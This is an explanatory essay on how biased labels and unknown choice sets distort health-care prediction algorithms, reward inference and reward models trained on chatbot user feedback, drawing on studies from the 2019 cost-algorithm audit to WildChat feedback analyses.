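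The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who worked together on the 2019 study, had already described the general problem in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017). They argued that health data measure both the inputs and the outcome imperfectly, and that models trained on them can reproduce and even magnify existing errors. Someone who visits doctors often will have more recorded diagnoses this year and is also more likely to have any new illness recorded next year, so a model trained on such records will partly predict who goes to the doctor.

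Labels also reflect doctors' mistakes. Obermeyer (2023) reports in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* that up to 90% of emergency room tests for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, are wasted, while missed heart attacks remain a leading cause of malpractice claims. A model trained on doctors' testing decisions would copy both errors.

In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021), Mullainathan and Obermeyer add that this source of bias is harder to detect than others. If a data set contains too few Black patients, for example, a model will often predict their outcomes less accurately, and comparing accuracy between groups may reveal the problem. But a distorted label can leave accuracy equal between groups, because the test data contain the same distortion as the training data.

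Adding more inputs can make label bias worse. If two patients each cost $5,000 last year, but one lives next to a hospital and the other lives two hours away, the distant patient is probably sicker, because people tend to use less care when it is hard to reach. But the nearby patient will probably cost more next year, because some of last year's illness will pass but the hospital will still be close. Adding distance to the model would therefore make it better at predicting cost but worse at predicting illness.

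Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a general version of this result, using neighborhoods and arrests as their main example. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to add an input to a model trained on a flawed label. Leaving the input out gives better predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it rises with the label but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. The proof assumes that the new input affects the prediction linearly. Developers can measure how the input relates to the label, but they usually have to rely on assumptions about how the records arose to determine how it relates to the true outcome. If the label differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, adding inputs generally helps, as most developers expect.

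### How past use becomes future use

A score based on past spending also affects the spending that later models will learn from. Patients in care management get extra appointments and home care, which then appear in their insurance claims. A patient who just misses the cutoff gets none of this and leaves no record of having needed it. *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms*, an audit of three American prediction tools, warns of "a vicious cycle" in which biased decisions make it even harder for marginalized patients to get good care.

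Such a loop can hide its own error, as the example of the two imaginary districts shows. Their records listed 800 and 400 patients despite equal need. Suppose the ministry can pay for 1,200 patients and divides the money according to those records. The next year, the first district treats 800 people and the second treats 400, because that is what their budgets allow. The ministry's forecast of use is exactly right, so its analysts see no reason to revise it. If the ministry had funded 600 patients in each district, a forecast of 600 would have been just as accurate.

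The gap stays the same in this example, but a different rule can widen it. If the ministry moved the money for 100 patients each year to whichever district had more recorded use, the figures would become 900 and 300, then 1,000 and 200. A cutoff score can have a similar effect because it gives extra help to people just above the line and none to people just below it.

It is unclear how strong this loop is in care management. Obermeyer and colleagues note that these programs increase spending on primary care and home health assistance, which would help keep enrolled patients' scores high. But the programs also aim to prevent emergencies, and a patient who avoids a long hospital stay may cost less overall. A model trained on cost might then drop the patients the program had helped most. The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of the program on patients' measured health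 in the year they studied. The loop is therefore unlikely to explain their results, though it could still distort later versions of a model.

### Audits and changes since 2019

The study did not name the product, but New York's regulators did in October 2019, when they wrote to UnitedHealth Group about its program Impact Pro, as FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports. They told the company to show that the program was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. In the letter, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, they objected that relying on past spending favored white patients because they had had greater access to care. Meanwhile, the researchers had begun working with the manufacturer, without pay, to add better measures of health to a future version.

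Auditors have since turned the study's approach into a general procedure. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), from the Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth, has auditors begin by asking what an ideal algorithm would predict, which makes them more likely to notice that the label is a substitute for that target.

Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, reviewed seven prominent health algorithms and found concerns about label bias in several besides the cost model. In an early heart risk score, for example, the label was too narrow rather than distorted by access to care. The score predicted only coronary heart disease and left out heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. A later tool covered more conditions but also left out heart failure. The American Heart Association has since released equations that include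 it.

Coots and colleagues also show how to build a better label. For a model of diabetes risk, they counted people as having diabetes if a blood test or an earlier diagnosis indicated it. Relying on diagnoses alone could have understated the risk in groups with less access to doctors. They warn against forcing a model to select equal shares of each group, because groups can differ in their true risk. Obermeyer and colleagues likewise recommend changing the label rather than the statistical method.

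Other researchers have tried to detect bad labels automatically. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applied one such method to the three labels from the 2019 study and reports that 1,024 records, about 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the least biased one. This could save a developer a good deal of work, but only if a better label is already among the candidates.

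In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) proposes a test for whether a model is predicting the wrong thing. The developer names a quantity that the model should not be predicting, such as race, and checks whether the model predicts every acceptable outcome better than it predicts that quantity. In a university admissions example, the test confirmed this for gender but not for race. Neither result settles whether the model is predicting the wrong thing. The program in the 2019 study would probably have passed a test against race, since it predicted cost far better than it could have predicted who was Black. A measure of access, such as how often someone visits a doctor, might be a more revealing comparison.

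A system's own decisions can also determine which outcomes it records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies how much researchers can learn from such incomplete records about the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, using enrollment in care management as an example.

### The same blind spot in reward models

Developers commonly test a reward model on held-out data, which are recorded judgments or actions that they did not use to train it. This test shows whether the model has found patterns that extend beyond its training examples, but not whether the label measures what the developers care about, because the held-out records came from the same process as the training records.

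Suppose a company trains a reward model to predict whether users will copy a chatbot's answer. The chatbot gives two kinds of answer, and 60% of users find each kind useful. Everyone who finds the first kind useful copies it. People mostly read the second kind on phones, where copying is awkward, so only half of those who find it useful copy it. The logged copy rates are 60% and 30%. A reward model that predicts these rates will do as well as possible on the held-out data, while one that correctly rates the two kinds as equally useful will do worse. A developer who selects for held-out accuracy will therefore choose the wrong model.

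Checking accuracy separately for each group of users would not help, because the model could predict copying equally well for phone and laptop users, just as the hospital's program predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients.

Implicit feedback is more vulnerable to this problem than side-by-side comparisons are, because it depends on what users were shown, while raters comparing two answers see both. Access can still affect which users' requests enter the comparisons and whether the raters know enough to judge the answers.

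An error in a reward model can also spread further than an error in a ranking of patients. The hospital's program could only reorder existing patients. A reward model's scores shape the chatbot's answers, and users' reactions to those answers may become the next round of training data. To catch the error, a developer needs a second measurement that isn't affected by the same obstacles, like the blood tests, which did not depend on what patients had spent. A chatbot's developer could contact a random sample of users a few days later, including those who copied nothing, and ask whether the answer solved their problem.

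## Inferring a reward when the person's options are unknown

Reward inference is computer science's version of revealed preference. It is called inverse reinforcement learning when the choices form a sequence, such as the turns on a route. A program takes a record of what somebody did and searches for the reward, a numerical score for each option, that best explains it. Like any use of revealed preference, this depends on knowing the choice set (the options available to the person), which records seldom include.

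### The Boltzmann model

People don't always pick what suits them best, so the usual model treats choice as noisy. Under the Boltzmann model, which borrows its formula from physics, the probability that a person picks option c from the choice set C is

P(c | r, C) = e^(β r(c)) / Σ e^(β r(c′)), summing over every option c′ in C

Here r(c) is the reward of option c. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses options with higher reward. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose any option, and at very high β the person almost always chooses the best one. With two options and β = 1, this is the formula developers use to train reward models on pairs of answers.

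Access affects the probabilities through the denominator, which sums over the options in C. Adding an option to C lowers the probability of every other option, and an option outside C has no chance of being picked, however high its reward.

Economists have used the same formula for half a century under the name multinomial logit. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economics and machine learning reached the same choice probabilities from different assumptions. Economists assume that people always take their best option but know things about the options that the analyst doesn't, so their choices look random from outside. The machine learning version assumes that people directly prefer to vary what they do.

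To infer a reward, the program starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(r | c, C) ∝ P(c | r, C) × P(r)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A candidate reward gains probability if it made the observed choice likely.

### A clinic and a pharmacy

Suppose a woman goes to a pharmacy whenever she is ill, because there is no clinic near her home. A program starts with even odds on two hypotheses: the clinic has reward 2 for her and the pharmacy 0, or the reverse. It sets β to 1.

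If the program treats both places as available, it calculates that a woman who prefers the pharmacy goes there with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and that a woman who prefers the clinic goes to the pharmacy with probability 0.12. One visit to the pharmacy therefore raises the program's estimate of the probability that a woman prefers it from 0.5 to 0.88. Each further visit multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and after five visits the probability exceeds 0.9999.

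The true choice set contains only the pharmacy, so she goes there with probability 1 under either hypothesis. Her visits therefore carry no information about her preference, and the probability of each hypothesis stays at 0.5 however many visits are observed. If the inference wrongly assumes she had other options, more visits strengthen the wrong conclusion.

A more careful program could treat the clinic's existence as unknown. In the last column below, the program assigns even odds to her having a clinic nearby throughout the period.

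| Pharmacy visits recorded | Both places assumed available | Only the pharmacy assumed available | Clinic's availability uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 5 | Over 0.9999 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 20 | Over 0.9999 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

*Probability that the woman prefers the pharmacy*

The estimate in the last column rises a little and then drifts back toward 0.5. Even a woman who prefers the pharmacy would use a nearby clinic about one time in eight, so a long run of visits only to the pharmacy gradually becomes evidence that she has no clinic nearby. Including uncertainty about access in the program's model prevents false certainty about her preference, but the program still can't determine what that preference is.

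The mistake matters most when somebody acts on it. A ministry that believed the first estimate would see no point in building a clinic. Rawat and Rust explain more generally that many rewards can fit the same behavior equally well but predict different behavior once circumstances change. For example, a program could set the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often people took it. That reward would fit past behavior perfectly but would generally differ from the true one.

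### When the assumed options are wrong

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) was an early attempt to work out which errors about a person's options are most harmful. It opens with a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a larger, cheaper packet will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

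"Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference" sorts errors by how the robot's assumed options differ from the real ones and by whether the best option across both lists was open to the person. It leaves out cases where the person does something the robot thought impossible, because the robot can detect those and fall back on safe behavior, and this leaves five classes.

| Options the robot assumes | Best option was open to the person | Best option was not open to the person |
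|---|---|---|
| Too few | A1: mean regret 0.04 | Cannot arise |
| Too many | A2: mean regret −0.04 | B2: mean regret 0.23 |
| Some missing and some extra | A3: mean regret 0.00 | B3: mean regret 2.06 |

The figures come from simulations on four grids of 20 by 20 squares, with "lava" on some of the squares. A robot starts in one corner and has 35 steps to reach a goal in the opposite corner. It is given the value the person places on the goal but has to infer the value they place on lava and on each extra step. For every class and grid, Freedman and colleagues randomly generated six pairs of choice sets. One set in each pair held the person's real options, and the other held the options the robot assumed they had. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in their own set. The robot then inferred a reward twice, once with the real options and once with the wrong ones, and planned a route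 from each reward. Regret is how much worse the second route scored under the person's true reward.

Median regret was zero in every class because the error usually shifted the robot's beliefs too little to change its route. The averages differ because a few errors produced high regret, reaching 24.7 in B3. Regret can also be negative, since a wrong assumption sometimes happens to push the robot toward the truth.

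This kind of luck explains why the results for A1 and A2 mirror each other. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero under two conditions: the person would give the same demonstration from the actual option set as from the assumed one, and each pair of sets is as likely as the same pair with the roles swapped. Swapping the sets turns any loss into an equal gain, so the two cancel out. The theorem is correct, but its conditions don't fit problems of access. Analysts who overlook barriers assume options that people lack far more often than they miss options that people have, and a patient who wants a clinic but has none would choose differently if she had one.

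Another simulation used a more realistic mistake. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as many people would on hearing the word "goal", while the robot also allowed for routes that ended elsewhere. One of those routes avoided the lava altogether, but the person never considered it and demonstrated a long route through lava instead. The robot took this as evidence of their preferences. This one missing option led to a regret of 0.666.

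In the worst case, the robot infers the opposite of the person's preferences. Suppose a person can choose only between two long routes through lava and picks the slightly less bad one. If the robot compares that route only with shorter routes that have less lava, the person seems to have chosen the worst option, and the robot infers that they like both lava and long routes.

Freedman and colleagues found this reversal only in class B3, and they suggest that robots should err toward assuming a large set of options. That advice depends on the person having at least two options, so it is dangerous for people with the poorest access. If the person had a real choice and the robot's list includes everything they could do, the list contains something worse than what they picked. The woman with no clinic had only one option. If she would rather use a clinic, her case belongs to B2, yet the program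 still infers the reverse of her preference with near certainty.

The simulations are small, and Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that randomly generated choice sets are unrealistic. The average regrets are weak evidence of how often such errors occur in practice.

### Learning the obstacles along with the rewards

Later theory suggests that the problem extends well beyond toy grids. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examined the three most common models of behavior, including the Boltzmann model, and found that none is robust to even slight errors in the transition function, which describes what each action leads to. A program makes this kind of error if it assumes a patient can take a bus to a clinic when the bus no longer runs.

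One approach is to infer people's preferences and obstacles from the same records. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated travelers on a small grid. Some travelers like grass and others like rocks, but none can cross water. The program takes 20 unlabeled routes, groups them by apparent taste, estimates what each group likes, and then looks for squares that might be impassable.

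Marking a square as forbidden removes every route that crosses it from the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which raises the probability of the remaining routes. The program considers only squares that nobody visited. It repeatedly marks the one that most improves the fit to all the groups together, and stops when the improvement becomes too small. Over 50 runs, it found about 96% of the forbidden squares, and about 87% of the squares it marked as forbidden really were.

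The program's false alarms were ordinary squares that no traveler had reason to cross. It mistook a lack of interest for a lack of access, the reverse of the pharmacy error. The method also assumes that everyone faces the same obstacles, which is more reasonable for water than for health care. If one patient with a car reaches a distant clinic, the program rules out the clinic as a barrier for everyone, including patients who have no car. It would then attribute those patients' absence to preference. Shah and colleagues propose applying the method to cancer treatment, where patients share clinical limits but differ in how they weigh survival against side effects. The assumption fits that case better, as long as all the patients can get the same treatments.

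Much related work recovers constraints but not rewards. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, give the program the rewards but not the constraints. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) reduces the number of demonstrations needed by requesting informative ones, but it too recovers only constraints.

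Records can also omit what a person knew. If a doctor noticed something at the bedside but didn't chart it, a sensible treatment can look like a mistake. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that standard methods can learn misleading rewards from such records. They calculate the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions look optimal. This could help an analyst find suspicious gaps, but applying it everywhere would mean assuming that the experts never err.

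Programs can also ask people questions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) keeps the Boltzmann model but lets a person's attention vary across the features of a task, so demonstrations reveal a lot about some features and little about others. The robot then asks for targeted explanations to correct the reward. Asking the woman at the pharmacy whether she had anywhere else to go would be more informative than observing any number of further visits.

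### Preferences and the process behind choices

Even a complete list of a person's options would not be enough to determine what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behavior as the product of a reward and a "planner", the process that turns the reward into action, including the person's biases and mistakes. They consider a program that has perfect information about the person's surroundings and can predict everything the person will do. The program still can't infer a unique reward, because for any reward, some planner would produce the same behavior.

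Suppose the woman now has a clinic next door to the pharmacy but still always uses the pharmacy. Three explanations predict the same visits. She may prefer the pharmacy and choose accordingly, she may prefer the clinic but always choose the option she likes less, or she may have no preference and go to the pharmacy out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that scientists can't dismiss the second and third accounts, which seem silly, by their usual method of preferring simple theories. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to that length, so a reward and its exact opposite are about equally simple. Some absurd accounts, such as pure habit with no preferences at all, are close to the simplest possible.

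The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that any sensible account of a real person is more complicated than the absurd ones. People's biases vary with the person and the situation, and describing them takes a lot of detail. This argument is plausible, but the conclusion about opposite rewards doesn't depend on it.

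Not knowing a person's options is an easier problem than not knowing how they choose among them. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that, under the Boltzmann model, watching someone in two sufficiently different environments reveals their rewards up to a constant. The American studies of patients who moved between regions used a similar idea. But observing a patient through any number of moves would not rule out the possibility that she always chooses what she likes least. An analyst can also check whether a clinic exists, but needs some standard of good choosing to judge whether a patient chose well.

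Armstrong and Mindermann call such standards "normative assumptions", and point out that people must share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants. The Boltzmann model includes the assumption that, when β is positive, people are more likely to choose what they value more. This is reasonable for most choices, but it doesn't help when a woman has only one option or has come to want only what she can get.

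*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses methods that learn the link between rewards and behavior from cases where the rewards are known. In health care, an analyst could interview some patients about what they wanted, compare their answers with their records, and apply the resulting pattern to other patients. The analyst would still have to trust the interviews, and the pattern would be misleading for patients whose access to care differed from that of the patients interviewed.

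### What economists assume to get an answer

Economists have worked on unknown options since the 1970s. They call the options a person actually considers a consideration set. In *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, Molinari (2020) notes that when researchers can't observe choice sets, choices may provide no information about preferences, and researchers must then either make stronger assumptions or collect better data.

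Policy changes sometimes provide data on how people choose when they have more options. Gaynor, Propper and Seiler (2016), in *Free to Choose?*, studied a reform that removed constraints on patients' choice of hospital in the English NHS. Patients became more responsive to clinical quality after the reform. An analyst who inferred preferences directly from the earlier records would have underestimated how much patients cared about quality.

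Without a reform, researchers can look for smaller changes that affect only what is available. *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints* (Agarwal and Somaini, 2025) studies kidney dialysis in California, where patients need treatment about three times a week and clinics have limited space. Agarwal and Somaini estimate that a patient's first-choice clinic accepts them only 59.1% of the time. A model that left this out would rate the largest clinics as most desirable, when some of them just have more room.

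Agarwal and Somaini separate preference from availability with two measurements. The first is how busy a clinic is compared with its usual level, which affects whether it admits a new patient but presumably not whether the patient would like to go there. The second is the patient's distance from the clinic, which affects the patient's preference but presumably not the clinic's decision. They prove that their general model needs both measurements, and that a researcher who lacks either must add stronger assumptions. They count a long journey as part of a patient's preferences, whereas a health planner would usually call it a barrier to access, so their estimates are closer to measuring demand than need.

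Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose?*, use people's responses to prices instead of a separate measurement of availability. If everyone with a certain insurance plan compares it with all its rivals, a $100 rise in its price should cause as much switching as a $100 cut in the price of every rival. Suppose 80 customers in 1,000 leave after the price rise but only 20 after the cut. In the simplest version of their model, the 20 were already paying attention, and the other 60 looked at rival plans only because their own became more expensive.

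The method works if attention follows either of two patterns or a mixture of them. People may stay with their current option until something prompts them to examine all the others, or they may notice each option independently, with a chance that depends on that option's own features. In a laboratory test, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl gave people known subsets of ten goods. From the choices alone, they accurately recovered people's preferences and how often each good had been available.

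They then applied the method to Medicare's prescription drug plans, where more than 90% of people stay in the same plan from year to year. If these people were fully informed and simply disliked switching, moving them automatically to cheaper plans would achieve nothing, because they would switch back. The estimates instead suggest that many weren't paying attention. Moving everyone would bring negligible benefits on average, but moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large ones.

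Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, assume much less and accept a less exact answer, which is a range of preferences that could explain the data. They require only that everyone chose from at least some minimum number of options, which must be two or more. Those options can differ between people and relate to their preferences in any way.

Barseghyan and colleagues study car insurance, using data on 111,890 households that chose a deductible, the part of a claim they pay themselves, of $100, $200, $250, $500 or $1,000. Raising the deductible from $100 to $200 lowered the premium by the same amount as raising it from $200 to $250. A household willing to take on $100 of extra risk for that saving should therefore take on another $50 for the same saving, and a household that isn't should stay at $100. Hardly anyone should choose $200, yet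 15.2% did, more than chose $100 and $250 combined. Assuming that each household considered at least three of the five deductibles, they find that at least 76% must have considered fewer than five. The choices alone can't rule out that some of these households saw every option and chose badly.

Assuming so little leaves a wide range of estimates. The average household would pay between $62 and $307 beyond the expected loss to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000. Two models with specific assumptions about how households come to consider a deductible gave ranges of $115 to $117 and $211 to $216. These ranges are narrow but differ by almost a factor of two, so most of their precision came from the assumptions.

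The method of Barseghyan and colleagues cannot be used to infer preferences if the minimum number of options is one, because any choice is then compatible with any preference. They can relax the requirement of at least two options if they know an upper limit on the share of people who had only one. For health care, that would mean using a map or a survey to find out how many patients have nowhere else to go.

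### Comparisons of two answers

Missing options are less of a problem when a developer chooses the options. If a rater compares two chatbot answers, the choice set is those two answers. Freedman and colleagues make this point about comparisons in general. The denominator of the Boltzmann formula then sums over the right options, provided the rater reads both answers.

A comparison between two chatbot answers shows only which one the rater prefers and, over many comparisons, by how much. Suppose a user without a clinic nearby asks about a persistent cough, and both answers recommend a pharmacy. The rater picks the clearer one. The reward model learns something about clarity, but nothing about the value of explaining how to see a doctor by video, because neither answer did so. If the chatbot later produces an answer that does, the model will still score it by extrapolating from answers that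 look similar. Letting raters mark both answers as inadequate would at least record that something was missing. Click logs often omit even the options the user saw.

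## What clicks and user feedback leave out

A person's reaction to a search result or a chatbot's answer reaches the training data only if the person has access to the service, the software shows them the item, they notice it, they do something the software logs, and the developer keeps the record. Small differences between groups multiply across these steps. If one group is 80% as likely as another to get past each of the five steps, it ends up with about a third as many records per person.

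### Who uses AI assistants

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population. In August 2025 the ratio was 4.6 in Singapore and 2.9 in Canada, but 0.27 in India and 0.2 in Nigeria. Use per working-age person was therefore about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. Anthropic (2026) found that this ratio rises strongly with national income, and saw no sign that low-use countries were catching up. By February 2026 the gap had widened slightly, with the top 20 countries accounting for 48% of use after adjusting for population, up from 45% (Anthropic, *Economic Index March 2026 report*, 2026).

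Low use doesn't prove that people lack access. Income predicts Claude use less well within the United States than it does between countries, and the share of workers in computer and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two thirds of the variation between states. That looks more like a difference in demand. Between countries, income could affect both access and demand, because people in richer countries can more easily afford a subscription and are also more likely to have desk jobs. These data can't separate the two explanations. Regional health spending figures had the same limitation until economists followed patients who moved.

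ChatGPT's users are more varied. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Since 2023, relative growth has been fastest in Africa and Asia and in less developed countries. But the gap between two countries can widen even when the one with fewer users grows faster. If one country goes from 1 user per 100 people to 6 while another goes from 20 to 40, the first has grown sixfold and the second has only doubled, yet the gap has risen from 19 users per 100 people to 34. OpenAI's figures also omit countries where ChatGPT doesn't operate, so the averages leave out the people with the least access.

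People who use an AI assistant may not be typical of their country. Anthropic found that coursework makes up a larger share of Claude use in the poorest countries than elsewhere, while the share of personal use is highest in rich countries. The company suggests that the first users in poorer countries tend to be students and technical workers, and that casual users arrive later. A developer who inferred what people in those countries want from early usage logs would overestimate their interest in coursework and coding.

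People who give up on a service stop appearing in its logs and in feedback from its long-standing users. Anthropic found that conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude, if the user had signed up at least six months earlier. The difference was still 3 to 4 points after adjusting for the task and other factors. Experienced users may have learned to ask better questions. Anthropic also acknowledges that it doesn't observe people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using Claude, and people whom Claude served badly were presumably more likely to stop.

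### What people see and notice

Researchers studied the next two steps closely in the 2000s, when search engines began to produce huge numbers of clicks. Their basic account is the examination model:

P(click) = P(user sees the result) × P(user finds it relevant, once seen)

The share of users who click a result is the share who see it, which depends on its position on the page, times the share of those who find it relevant, which depends on the result itself. This is the formula for the two districts, with seeing in place of access. Suppose 80% of users see the top result and 30% of those find it relevant, so 24% click. Only 20% see a result near the bottom, but 60% of those find it relevant, so 12% click, half as many even though the result is better.

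When the two results swap positions, the result that started on top gets clicks from 6% of users instead of 24%, so users must see the top position four times as often as the bottom one. The other result gets clicks from 48% of users at the top, twice what the first got there, so an analyst can tell that it is twice as relevant. The analyst still can't tell that the true relevances are 60% and 30%, because lower relevances and proportionally higher chances of being seen could produce the same clicks.

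In the best-known early experiment, published in 2005, Thorsten Joachims and colleagues tracked the eye movements of Cornell University students as they searched with Google. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. Google might have put the better result first, so the researchers swapped the top two for some students, who still clicked whichever result came first more often. When the researchers reversed all ten results, students clicked further down the page, so they were responding to quality as well as position.

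The examination model does not fully explain the Cornell finding, because the students had seen both results and still favored the first. They seem to have trusted Google's ranking, so position influenced their judgment of relevance as well as what they saw. Dividing clicks by the chance that a result was seen would not fully correct for that.

In 2008 Nick Craswell and colleagues at Microsoft reported a larger experiment. They swapped neighboring results on a major search engine and compared several explanations of the resulting clicks. The best explanation for the top few positions was a "cascade", in which people read from the top and stop at the first result that satisfies them. How many people see a result then depends on the results above it. Suppose the second result would satisfy half of the users who read it. It gets clicks from 10% of users if the first result satisfies 80% of them,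 because only 20% read on, but from 40% if the first result satisfies 20%.

A chatbot usually gives one answer at a time, so user feedback depends less on where an answer appears in a list. But users may not read to the end of a long answer, and they can't react to an answer the chatbot didn't give.

### Ratings that are missing for a reason

Asking for ratings avoids some of the ambiguity of clicks, but most people don't rate most things. This does little harm if ratings are missing at random, meaning that a person's opinion doesn't affect whether they give it. When opinions do affect this, statisticians call the ratings "missing not at random", and the collected ratings misrepresent people's opinions overall.

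In the 2000s, Benjamin Marlin and colleagues studied listeners to Yahoo's online radio service. They compared the ratings that listeners had chosen to give with ratings of songs that the researchers picked at random. The random songs received far more low ratings. Most listeners also said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

A difference in willingness to rate can have a large effect. Suppose 20 out of 100 listeners love a song and the other 80 do not. If half of those who love it rate it, but only a tenth of the others do, the service receives ten good ratings and eight poor ones. More than half of the ratings are good, although only one listener in five loves the song.

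### How a recommender narrows its own records

A recommender chooses what to show people, so its mistakes affect what it can learn later. Suppose 50% of a music service's listeners click a familiar song and 60% would click a new one. If the service tries the new song on ten people, there is about a one-in-six chance that four or fewer will click it. A service that always plays the song with the higher recorded click rate will then drop the new one. Nobody hears it again, so no later click can correct the estimate.

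The service does correct the opposite mistake, overrating a song. A song that only 40% of listeners would click has the same one-in-six chance of getting six or more clicks from its first ten listeners. The service will then keep playing it until its click rate falls below 50%. Over time, the service discovers which songs it has overrated but not which ones it has underrated. In the earlier example of the two districts, the loop began with a real difference in access, but here bad luck in a small sample is enough to create that difference.

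In simulations published in 2018, Allison Chaney and colleagues found a related effect: when a recommender learned from people's responses to its earlier recommendations, users' choices became more alike, but the users were no better off. A service can reduce the problem by showing some items at random, though users will sometimes get worse recommendations. Without such variation, even an enormous log contains almost no information about the items the service has stopped recommending.

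A chatbot trained on reactions to its own answers can narrow its records in the same way. If an early version explains a useful option badly and users complain, training may remove the option instead of improving the explanation.

### Few users give feedback

People rarely press a chatbot's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) studied 372 people who used Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, over nine weeks. They rated about 200 of its roughly 36,000 turns.

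Researchers look for feedback in what users write after a response, such as a complaint or a request to try again. *WildReward* (2026) and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) both searched for it in WildChat. This is a collection of conversations from people who let researchers keep their logs in exchange for free use of GPT models. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also counted how often users express satisfaction.

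| Source | What counts as feedback | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| *Reading Between the Lines* | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% of turns, in 2% of conversations |
| *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* | Praise or thanks | 1.25% of user messages |
| *WildReward* | An explicit complaint or correction | 17% of follow-up messages |
| Liu and colleagues | Praise, a complaint, a rephrased request or a request for missing information | 30 of 34 second messages in WildChat |

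The last two rows are surprisingly far apart for figures from the same collection, partly because they define feedback differently. *WildReward* classes 82% of follow-up messages as neutral, but notes that 14% of these are questions related to the previous answer, which may be indirect feedback. Including them would raise its total to only about 30%, so definitions can't explain the whole gap. Liu and colleagues read just 34 WildChat conversations, and the true share is probably well below their figure.

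All these methods find much more criticism than praise, partly because satisfied users often leave without commenting, as *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* points out. Dissatisfied users can leave too, and a method that depends on the next message misses both groups. About a third of the Cider Chat conversations contained only one user message, so they had no follow-up to judge.

### Who gives feedback

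The design of feedback tools affects what people report. *Constraining Participation* (2024), which surveyed early ChatGPT users, argues that ChatGPT's feedback features encourage quick comments on how well an answer performed and discourage discussion between users. It favors dialogue between companies and different sections of the public about what these systems are for. *Feedback by Design* (2026) examines four barriers to giving chatbots useful feedback and tests an interface, FeedbackGPT, meant to lower them.

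Much of the evidence on how feedback is skewed concerns the requests that prompt it. Liu and colleagues found that requests leading to praise were slightly more toxic on average in both WildChat and a second collection, LMSYS. People often praised a chatbot for going along with an improper request. In LMSYS, many of them were trying to "jailbreak" the chatbot, or get around its safety rules, and used praise to encourage it. But the WildChat requests that led to praise were also the clearest and most demanding.

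Some complaints are equally misleading. *WildReward* found that users sometimes objected when a chatbot had correctly refused a sensitive request. Most complaints seem to be about bad answers, though. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about as common before complaints as before other messages, so objections to correct refusals are probably a small share of all complaints.

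Surveys show who responds when a company asks for opinions directly. For its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users to take a survey and linked the answers of about 9,700 people to records of their use. It left out anyone with fewer than five sessions. Women made up 12% of this group, and about 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers.

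Computer and mathematical work makes up a similar share of survey responses and Claude use, and physical jobs such as construction are underrepresented in both, so these imbalances seem to mostly predate the survey. Managers made up 23% of respondents but management tasks only 4% of sessions, perhaps because managers also use Claude for other kinds of work. The report doesn't establish whether few women use Claude or few of those who do respond. By contrast, OpenAI estimates that people with typically female names now account for most ChatGPT use, though men's names still dominate in some countries, including Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali.

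### What silence can mean

When a user does nothing after reading an answer, a developer may be tempted to count it as a bad one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, explain why this fails, using copying as their example:

recorded copy = preference × action

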